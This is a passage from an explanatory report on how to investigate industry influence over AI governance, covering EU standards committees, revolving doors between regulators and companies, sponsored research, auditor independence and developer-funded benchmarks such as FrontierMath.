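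The two results may be compatible. The Commission did not define "independents" in its reply or say how many people answered. If the term covers consultants, moving the 24 consultants out of industry in the campaigners' count would cut industry's share from 55% to 38%. Neither side has released the data needed to check this. The Commission says it does not know the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each one.

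The national committees that decide the votes may matter more, and some of them do publish their membership lists. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) puts industry's share of members at 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees, and can reportedly pay consultants to speak for it elsewhere. One expert recalled a JTC 21 meeting where people from seven countries made similar points, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager." Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, but can help to shape it.

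### Did companies slow the work down?

The standards were due in April 2025, but slides published by the Council of the EU show the deadline moving to August 2026. The first standard, on quality management, gained legal force on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The draft on risk management, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry only in May 2026. A draft on cybersecurity reached the same stage that month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives its publication date as January 2027.

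The best evidence on whether companies slow committees down comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the standards that let computers communicate. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied the task force's work from 1993 to 2003. The task force also publishes documents that it does not endorse as standards. These go through the same publication process, but participants have little to gain by fighting over them, so Simcoe used them to estimate how long a standard would have taken without conflict. Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight months of extra deliberation for a typical standard.

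In Simcoe's model, this can happen even if nobody wants delay. Each member of a committee sponsors one proposal and gains a private benefit, ω (omega), if it wins, for example because the company owns a patent or can avoid redesigning a product. The member with the best proposal can offer concessions to the others, who receive a fraction γ (gamma) of the value that member gives up. If ω is zero, nobody minds whose proposal wins, and if γ is 1, the winner can compensate the losers in full. In either case, the committee waits only while the likely improvement in the technology is worth the delay. When ω is above zero and γ is below 1, the other members hold out for their own proposals and the committee takes too long on average.

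The internet study concerned compatibility standards, which companies generally need to sell products that work together. Some companies may have been better off without the AI Act's standards, since delays to the standards also delayed the companies' duties under the Act. JTC 21 lost more than a year to the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, and some participants interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory, mostly anonymously, suspected that large technology companies had delayed the work on purpose. The Commission's review of all the drafts in February 2025 also found ordinary technical problems, such as requirements at the wrong level of detail and unclear links between standards.

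The committee's minutes could help show whether companies were stalling or the subject was simply hard. If companies were stalling, their experts should have reopened points the group had already settled, and the drafts those experts edited should have run later than drafts of similar difficulty with other editors. If the subject was simply hard, all the drafts should have run late, whoever edited them.

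### Evidence from accounting and international standards

An expert's previous employer may matter more than their current one. In *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (2013), Abigail Allen and Karthik Ramanna studied the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules. Its members give up their previous jobs to work there full-time, so a count of current employers would show no industry members. Yet members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that made accounts more relevant but less reliable, partly because they favoured valuing assets at current market prices. This is a correlation, and those members may sincerely have thought such accounts more useful to investors. The finding is still a good reason to record experts' earlier employers as well as their current ones.

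How a country organises its standard-setting also affects how much influence its companies have. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies about their part in international standard-setting. They concluded that European companies had more influence than American ones at ISO and the IEC because each European country is represented by one national body, while the American system is split among many competing organisations. If Corporate Europe Observatory's informants are right, large US companies have got round this disadvantage by joining the European national bodies.

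### Standards that begin in an industry group

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes recommended practices for testing frontier models and managing their risks. Counting its seats would be pointless because membership is for companies that develop such models. An investigator should instead keep dated copies of its publications and search later laws, codes and formal committee drafts for their wording.

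Doing this matters particularly in California, because a company could cite the forum's documents as evidence of the "industry-consensus best practices" that SB 53 mentions. Companies might gain a similar option in Europe. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to let European standard-setters use outside technical specifications more widely, and to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four. Borrowed wording would show where a rule came from, but it wouldn't show that the rule was bad.

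### When heavy industry participation works

The Commission defends industry's large role by saying that the work needs people with detailed technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. Standards do need to be usable by engineers to protect anyone. The Commission also rejected a proposal to give JTC 21 the same conflict-of-interest rules as its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. Jan Ellsberger, who heads ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, told Euronews that standards arrive faster when industry is more committed. Simcoe's results suggest the opposite when companies have competing technologies, though Ellsberger may be right about subjects on which companies broadly agree.

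Private committees have long written industrial standards. Yates and Murphy trace the consensus process to the engineering societies of the late nineteenth century, and most of its standards are still voluntary. A company that pushes a poor design into a voluntary compatibility standard risks being left with products that nobody can connect to. But much of the harm from a weak safety standard may fall on people who neither wrote the standard nor bought the product. Companies therefore have less incentive to get a safety standard right, and somebody outside the committee has to check it.

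The Commission has done some of that checking for JTC 21. Seven of its officials had registered as observers by February 2026, and about a dozen helped review drafts a year earlier. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways for it to encourage more openness.

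JTC 21 falls furthest short of the internet task force on openness. The task force's public records made Simcoe's study possible. The EU's highest court has ruled that the public has a right of access to finished harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the court has not decided whether this right extends to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. The Commission argues that it does not, because a draft has no legal effect and disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

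The Commission advises outsiders who want the minutes to register with their national body and ask to take part. Those who join can see the documents but should not pass them on, and the code of conduct restricts naming other participants. An investigator could still ask for permission to publish totals by type of employer, which would identify nobody. The inclusiveness task group's questionnaire already collected such figures, so CEN and CENELEC could release them with the number of replies and a definition of "independents".

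## Following money and staff between companies, experts and regulators

An academic who sits on a standards committee as an independent expert may run a laboratory on company grants, and an official who has never worked in industry may hope to work there later. Such ties are common and often useful. To find out whether a tie affects what a person or organisation says or decides, an investigator has to compare their statements or decisions with and without it. Economists have done this for non-profits that receive corporate donations and for officials who leave to join firms they used to regulate.

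### Donations and comments to regulators

American corporate foundations must list every grant above $5,000 in a public tax filing. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched these filings with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. It covered 892 large companies that had commented and about 11,000 non-profits that had both commented and received a grant from a corporate foundation.

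In a typical year, the chance that a given company and a given non-profit would comment on the same rule was 0.175%. If the company had given the non-profit money that year or the year before, the chance was 0.133 percentage points higher, an increase of 76%. The estimate compares each pair with itself in other years, so it does not simply reflect drug companies giving to health charities and both commenting on health rules. In the strictest version of the test, donations made after the comments were not linked to a higher chance of commenting on the same rule.

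The content of the comments changed much less. After a grant, a non-profit's comments resembled the donor's more closely by about 6% of a standard deviation, a small difference that could be due to chance. A separate check found no closer match between donors and recent grantees in how negative their comments were.

Agencies seemed to pay more attention to a company when one of its grantees had also commented. The discussion an agency published with its final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment, and agencies that habitually name commenters cited the company 33% more often. This is weak evidence of influence on the rule itself, because agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, as Love found.

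The main innocent explanation is that companies fund groups that already agree with them. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a non-profit that works for affordable housing and credit. The next year both told a bank regulator that a proposed mortgage rule would shut borrowers out. Greenlining had its own reason to say so, since large down payments keep poor families from buying homes, and Bertrand and colleagues do not accuse either of deception. But a grant can pay for a comment the group would not otherwise have written, and an agency that doesn't know about the money will read the two comments as independent.

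A change of position after funding is better evidence of influence. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an American association of children's dentists, the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". Investigators should look for reversals like this on a single question, then check whether new research or leadership could explain them.

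The sums are large enough to justify tracing them. Companies in the study gave about $251 million a year to non-profits that commented on the same rules as they did, compared with an estimated $538 million spent on lobbying the same agencies. Much of the charitable money surely had other purposes. An earlier paper by the same team, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that politics may motivate 6.3% of corporate charitable giving. Neither study could trace gifts that companies made directly or that executives made from their own money.

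### What sponsorship does to research

Drug research shows how funding can affect scientific findings without leaving obvious faults in the studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They had too few papers to say anything useful about how the studies reported harms.

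The sponsored studies were no worse on most of the standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the usual checks do not detect whatever causes the bias. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) mentions that a sponsor can affect a study before it has any data, by framing the question and choosing the design.

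Companies might also sponsor trials mainly of products they expect to do well. That would produce a gap in results without any distortion, but it wouldn't explain another of the review's findings, that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones.

A company-funded study of AI safety can use sound methods and still mislead. Suppose several teams have tested whether safety filters stop models from giving dangerous advice. The investigator should collect all the studies on that question, record who funded each one, and ask someone who cannot see the funders to code the results separately from the conclusions. If the company-funded studies are more reassuring, the investigator should then check whether they tested newer filters or easier attacks. A developer may have offered researchers its best filter, in which case the result would be accurate for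 that filter but misleading about the developer's other filters.

### Who pays for AI safety research

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2024. Many named academic research as a way for companies to gain influence, but most did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Since then, companies have continued to pay for research that regulators may rely on, in at least one case through a government body.

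In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and OpenAI pledged £5.6 million in February 2026. The institute now runs a grant programme with money from companies whose models it tests. The programme may well pay for good research that nobody else would fund. An investigator would want to know who chooses the grantees, whether a backer can see or block a proposal, and whether the institute treats backers differently when it tests their models.

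American tax filings omit much of the support that AI companies give. Companies do not have to list grants they make directly instead of through a foundation, and the filings do not show free use of models or early access to unreleased ones. For a small laboratory, losing that access could hurt more than losing a grant. Published papers often acknowledge such help, so they are a good place to start. The investigator should record what each group received and when, and whether the company could review the work before publication.

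The next step is to set those dates beside what the group told regulators, and to compare the group with similar ones that received nothing. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant are an especially good comparison, because they probably resembled the winners beforehand. A funder that wanted to answer its critics could release its application scores so that researchers could identify these applicants.

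Philanthropic money can come with company ties too. Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic. Moskovitz has reportedly moved his Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, so he would no longer gain personally, but the non-profit would have an interest in the company's value. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Jaan Tallinn, another major funder of safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

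Some opponents of AI regulation see these ties as a sign that the groups with this funding speak for Anthropic. But Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk by 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, so its concern about safety cannot have come from the investment. Some grantees may still have become gentler with Anthropic than with its competitors. An investigator could test this by comparing what the same group said about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google after similar incidents, and checking whether the pattern changed when the financial tie began.

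### Whether officials go easy or get tough

People usually suspect that the revolving door makes officials go easy on firms that might hire them. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes the former congressman Barney Frank, who thought it contrary to human nature to criticise a company and then hope for a job there. It is just as plausible that officials would be tougher, because a firm that wants to hire someone who understands the rules will look for skill, which an official can show by winning hard cases. Officials might also favour complicated rules, since their knowledge of those rules would be worth more to a future employer.

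Officials can favour a company in the hope of a later job without ever making a deal with it. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that bribery needs some explicit agreement, which a whistleblower might reveal, whereas the revolving door can work through industry norms and past behaviour. An official only has to notice which officials were hired before. Investigators are therefore unlikely to find an incriminating email and should study the officials' decisions.

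The best evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms, nearly all law firms, that later hired some of those examiners. In their 2024 revision, examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure adjusts for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's success with other examiners. The office assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners could not easily have picked out simple applications from firms they liked.

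Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether the examiners approved these firms' applications and later joined them simply because they thought highly of the firms. The favouritism was about 7 percentage points in years when private employers were hiring little and 16 points in years of strong job growth, though an examiner's opinion of a firm should not depend on the economy. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, the areas where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern. The patents granted to future employers attracted 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

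*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 enforcement lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. The lawyers worked on 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. Those who left for firms specialising in SEC work seem to have been tougher beforehand. In their cases, the SEC collected more in damages and was more likely to refer the case for criminal prosecution and to charge the chief executive. Damages were 28% higher when the future employer was at the 75th percentile for specialisation instead of the median.

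On some measures, however, lawyers bound for specialist firms had been more lenient if they worked in Washington or were joining a firm with many former SEC staff. deHaan and colleagues could not see the cases that lawyers chose not to bring, where a favour would be easiest to hide, and their study left out senior leaders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) notes an argument that the career moves of SEC division heads may expose regulators to cultural bias, which case outcomes might not reveal.

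Evidence on banking regulators also goes against the common suspicion that regulators trade leniency for jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. If they were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left at those times. But banks in trouble with their regulators may need more people who understand enforcement, and Lucca and colleagues accept that such totals cannot rule out favours to particular banks.

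Credit-rating analysts, like regulators, judge firms that may hire them. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compares analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. It finds that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved, with no sign that they inflated those of other firms. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. Elisabeth Kempf's study of Moody's analysts found that those who later changed jobs were on average no worse at rating their future employers, but ProMarket reports that their performance on those ratings deteriorated in their final year at Moody's.

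### Measuring favour towards a future employer

An official can be strict in general but lenient with one firm. Patents granted by examiners who later left attracted 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, except when the applicant was a likely employer. A study of the examiners' average performance alone would have missed this favouritism. The SEC results could miss it too, because they measure how tough the lawyers were overall, not how they treated the firms they later joined.

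Counting departures is even less informative. In the SEC sample, 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms, and if anything they had been tougher than their colleagues. At the patent office, examiners who left handled only 7% of the applications, yet they favoured particular firms. Someone who ranked the two agencies by staff turnover could easily have investigated the SEC instead of the patent office.

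The useful measure compares an official's decisions on a future employer with the same official's decisions on other firms, before and after the job became a prospect. Let F₀ and F₁ be the share of decisions that went the future employer's way before and after that date, and let O₀ and O₁ be the same shares for other firms. The apparent favour is

(F₁ − F₀) − (O₁ − O₀).

Suppose an official at a safety institute rules on companies' requests to soften or delay test findings, and later joins one of the companies.

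| Requests the official granted | Before the job prospect | After |
|---|---|---|
| From the future employer | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| From other companies | 24 of 60 (40%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

The official's approval rate rose by 10 percentage points for other companies and 30 for the future employer, so the apparent favour is 20 points. However, the future employer may have started making better requests. If colleagues who stayed at the institute also raised their approval rate by 10 points more for that company than for the others, half of the apparent favour is probably due to the company's requests and not the official's hopes of a job.

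There are too few decisions here to prove anything about one person. If the decisions are independent, the uncertainty range around the 20 points is about −14 to 54. Ten officials with the same pattern would narrow it to between 9 and 31, which would be hard to explain by chance. To judge a single official, the investigator has to read the individual decisions and ask whether the stated reasons would have persuaded the official if another company had offered them.

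Investigators often find it hard to establish when an official first had the prospect of a private job. Senior US officials must tell their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for one, and investigators can request those notices. Where no notice exists, they can reasonably use the official's last year in the post instead, given what Kempf found.

The choice of comparison group also matters, because patent examiners were lenient both with the firm that later hired them and with nearby firms that might have. An AI researcher in government may hope for an offer from any of three or four frontier companies, and an investigator who compared those companies only with each other would miss leniency towards all of them. It would be better to compare how the researcher treats smaller developers, or how colleagues with no plans to leave treat the same frontier companies.

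### Moves between AI companies and safety institutes

People have moved in both directions between AI companies and government safety institutes. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI, became the US institute's head of AI safety in 2024. In 2025, the British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had come from OpenAI.

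None of these moves is evidence of favouritism. While Kelly was director, the US institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day in August 2024, so an investigator could compare how it treated the two companies. If the terms were the same and the institute handled both companies' results in the same way, her later job would be little reason to suspect favouritism. Nothing public suggests that she treated the companies differently.

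For officials who come from industry, we can compare how they treat their former employer with how they treat other companies. The evidence here is also mixed. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in toughness between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not, though they had a smaller set of cases for this comparison. But the study of US accounting rule-makers found that members from financial services favoured different kinds of standard from other members. Officials may be more likely to bring an industry's general outlook than a wish to help one firm, and comparing their treatment of different companies would not reveal that outlook.

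Safety institutes also make fewer clear decisions than patent examiners. Their staff often work in teams and test a handful of models a year. The investigator may have to compare smaller choices, such as which models the institute tested first, how long each test lasted, how seriously staff rated a weakness, and which of the company's edits they accepted before publication. If the institute does not record who made each choice, the investigator will not be able to make the comparison later.

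Public lists of job moves are incomplete. Professional networking sites cover many people but show only what those people choose to post. Former SEC staff must file a statement if they expect to represent a client before the agency soon after leaving, but POGO's *Revolving Regulators* identified cases in which people may have failed to do so. A search for only the names of AI companies could miss someone who moves to a consultancy that has those companies as clients.

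### Shares that officials own

An official can have a financial stake in a company without planning to work there. Senior US officials must publish their holdings each year, in broad bands of value, and report most share trades above $1,000 within 45 days. More junior staff, who may be the ones testing models, file confidential reports or none. The law bars officials from working on matters that affect their finances, but it exempts small holdings and diversified funds, and the government can grant waivers.

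David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, received such waivers. That November, The New York Times reported that he held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest. The total is a poor guide to his incentives, because almost any software start-up now has ties to AI and one large stake could matter more than hundreds of small ones. It would be more useful to list the decisions he took part in and compare their effects on companies in which he had a stake with their effects on similar companies in which he had none.

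A researcher who joins a safety institute from a frontier AI company may still own shares or options in that company, which could be worth far more than a government salary. The investigator should ask whether the researcher sold them before starting and, if not, who handled decisions about the company.

### The argument that institutes need the revolving door

Public bodies that cannot match industry salaries may struggle to keep experts as well as hire them. About 88% of staff who joined US bank regulators in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later. The best-educated staff left soonest. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the researchers' warning that limiting moves between regulators and banks could make it even harder to attract and keep skilled people.

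Tabakovic and Wollmann found the strongest evidence of favouritism, but they are also wary of restricting officials' moves to industry. The chance of a better job later may draw talented people into public service and make them work harder once there. This is a reasonable argument against long cooling-off periods, which delay such moves. But the banking figures come from agencies whose staff were free to leave, so they cannot be used to estimate how many good people would have refused the job under stricter rules.

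Even agencies that need to recruit from industry should not let officials work on cases involving a company they are about to join. A large agency can easily reassign the case. A small institute may have only one person who understands a particular test and only three or four companies to apply it to, so taking that person off one company's work could seriously weaken the testing. In that case, a second person, ideally from another country's institute, could review the official's decisions on that company before they take effect.

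## Testing whether evaluators are independent of the companies they test

An evaluator may need a developer's goodwill to do its job even if it owns no shares in the developer and employs nobody who hopes to work there. The developer may decide who tests its model, how long they have, what access they get, and whether the public sees the results. Contracts and published reports should record most of these decisions, so an inspector can check them without judging anyone's character.

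### Seven questions for a contract or report

| What the developer may control | What the inspector should ask |
|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Who picked the evaluator, and could the developer have replaced it after seeing a draft? |
| Payment | Who pays, does any of the money depend on the result, and does the developer supply anything free? |
| Access | Which versions of the model did the evaluator test, with which safety filters, and which internal records did it see? |
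| Time | How many working days did the evaluator have, and did it finish before release? |
| Scope | Who wrote the list of risks to test, and what did the evaluator ask to test but not get? |
| Publication | Who can veto, delay or edit the report, and may the evaluator say that this happened? |
| Future work | Can the developer end the arrangement without giving a reason, and what would the evaluator lose? |

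Developers will control some parts of an evaluation even when it is honest, because they have to protect customers' data and only they can grant access to an unreleased model. The inspector should therefore judge independence from all the answers together. A company that pays the fee but cannot edit the report or cancel next year's contract may have less influence over its evaluator than one that pays nothing but can veto publication.

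### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these terms matter comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. As safeguards, audit firms could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify them for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

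The researchers and the regulator tried a different system for two years, starting in 2009. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For the 233 plants, they picked auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges that could not compete for the audits made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

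Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

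The auditors' readings for particles in chimney smoke showed a telltale pattern. Under the old system, most of them were just inside the limit.

| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' repeat visits | 19% | 14% |
| Difference | 54 points | 25 points |

Bunching like this can occur even when auditors report honestly. Plants may spend just enough on filters to comply, or the regulator may have set the limit where most plants already were, which could be a sign of capture in how the limit was set. In either case, the colleges would have found the same bunching. Instead, they found that 59% of the plants under the old system exceeded the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%.

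Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution under the new one. Since the firms were the same, the difference came from the terms of their work. This is a good reason to inspect evaluators' contracts before considering their reputations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new terms as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but they did not randomise that step. The setting also differed from AI in ways that probably helped the new terms work. Auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants with the same methods, 42 audit firms were available in the first year, and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. AI has few qualified evaluators, no agreed way to measure many of the risks, and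 usually no penalty for a bad result.

### What changed when bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings provide a cleaner test of the effect of payment alone. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, instead of the investors who buy them, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Between those changes, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's in those years. Once issuers paid both agencies, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

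Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised ratings only for bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, meaning those expected to bring it larger fees or those with lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain this pattern. The higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, though, because S&P might have been too strict before.

Changing who pays can also replace one conflict of interest with another. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) offers preliminary evidence that agencies paid by investors may bias their ratings to suit those investors' existing holdings, though scrutiny by sophisticated investors can reduce the bias. Similarly, a non-profit AI evaluator funded by donors who fear catastrophe has an incentive to please them. An inspector should record what an evaluator's funders want, even when no developer is involved.

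### Two examiners for the same bank

Evaluators can be lenient even if the company neither chooses nor pays them directly. Many American banks with state charters have both a state and a federal supervisor, who take turns examining them on a schedule set by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that the two gave to the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by raising them more often. Banks whose state supervisors were relatively lenient were more likely to get into severe trouble later, so the leniency probably did harm.

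Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. State regulators seemed to care more about the local economy, and they had fewer staff and less money. None of the seven questions would have revealed this. A national AI safety institute could go easy on a large domestic developer for similar reasons, even if it had no improper tie to the company.

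State regulators disputed the study, and their professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers formal comments on an early version. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that the Federal Reserve made 76% of the downgrades at banks it supervised jointly with state regulators. It also reports that state regulators complained of bias because two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system. This was a fair concern, but the fixed rotation makes the result harder to dismiss because neither the banks nor the researchers chose who examined whom.

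AI regulators could use the same rotation, with two evaluators taking turns testing a developer in an order fixed beforehand. An inspector could then compare how severely each evaluator rated the developer. With only a few tests a year, this comparison would take a long time to show anything, so it would help if both evaluators tested the same model in the first year.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

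The Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do some of its certification work. Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator session, a delay that Boeing rated as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure,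 and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department was less critical of delegation, concluding in January 2020 that the system was sound and should continue, with improvements. Boeing said it had made mistakes, learned hard lessons and changed how it worked. The FAA could not easily have hired enough engineers to do all the work itself, and it had delegated certification for decades while flying became much safer.

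The survey is the most useful part of this case for early detection, because Boeing had the figures about two years before the first crash. An AI regulator could run a similar anonymous survey every year, covering everyone who tests models on a developer's premises or payroll. The regulator should collect the answers itself, since a company may not pass on unfavorable ones.

### Looking for bunching and repeating a sample

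The Gujarat study suggests checking AI evaluations for results bunched just inside a pass mark and having a second evaluator repeat a random sample of the tests. Bunching is easy to look for but can have an innocent explanation, and the repeated tests can show whether it does.

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 20% of a set of hazardous tasks. Over two years, evaluators chosen by developers report 50 results. Thirty are between 15% and 20%, and only two are above 20%. A second evaluator picks ten of the 50 tests at random and repeats each with 100 new tasks, matching the original tests in number and difficulty. Those ten tests averaged 17% originally and 23% when repeated. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, so the original results were probably too low.

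The first evaluator's results could be too low without any dishonesty, because the second evaluator may simply be better at drawing out a model's abilities. The second evaluator should therefore first repeat the original method on the same version of the model, then try its own. If a gap appears only with the new method, that suggests a difference in skill or effort.

A small sample will find a widespread problem but not a rare one. If a fraction *f* of results are false and the evaluator repeats *k* of them, the chance of picking at least one false result is

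1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 29% of results were false, as in Gujarat, five repeated tests would include at least one false result 82% of the time. If only 5% were false, the chance would be 23%.

Bunching is harder to find in AI because each company releases few models and many thresholds are not numerical. Companies also write and revise the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may have good scientific reasons, but a developer could also change a threshold so that its model passes. An inspector should apply both the old and the new threshold to the same results and see whether the verdict changes.

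### The benchmark that OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how a funder can gain access to a test. Epoch AI published the benchmark in November 2024 without making the answers public. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems; earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

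Epoch's associate director at the time, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test on problems held back from OpenAI.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, which solved about 10% of the problems. This result is much weaker evidence than the similar discrepancy the colleges found in Gujarat. OpenAI had released a different version from the one it tested in December, and it had probably given the earlier one more computing time. The two sets of problems also differed, whereas the colleges had measured the same pollutants at the same outlets, usually within a couple of weeks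 of the first measurement.

To find out whether access to the answers helped, an evaluator should compare a model's score on problems the developer had seen with its score on similar problems the developer had not seen. The evaluator should also test other developers' models on both sets, in case one is harder. Nothing public shows that OpenAI broke its promise. But an inspector cannot check a verbal promise, and the contract's secrecy kept outsiders from knowing to ask.

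### Choosing the best of several private tests

A developer can also mislead with results that are individually honest. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert the votes into scores, and the difference between two AI models' scores determines how often one should beat the other. An AI model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

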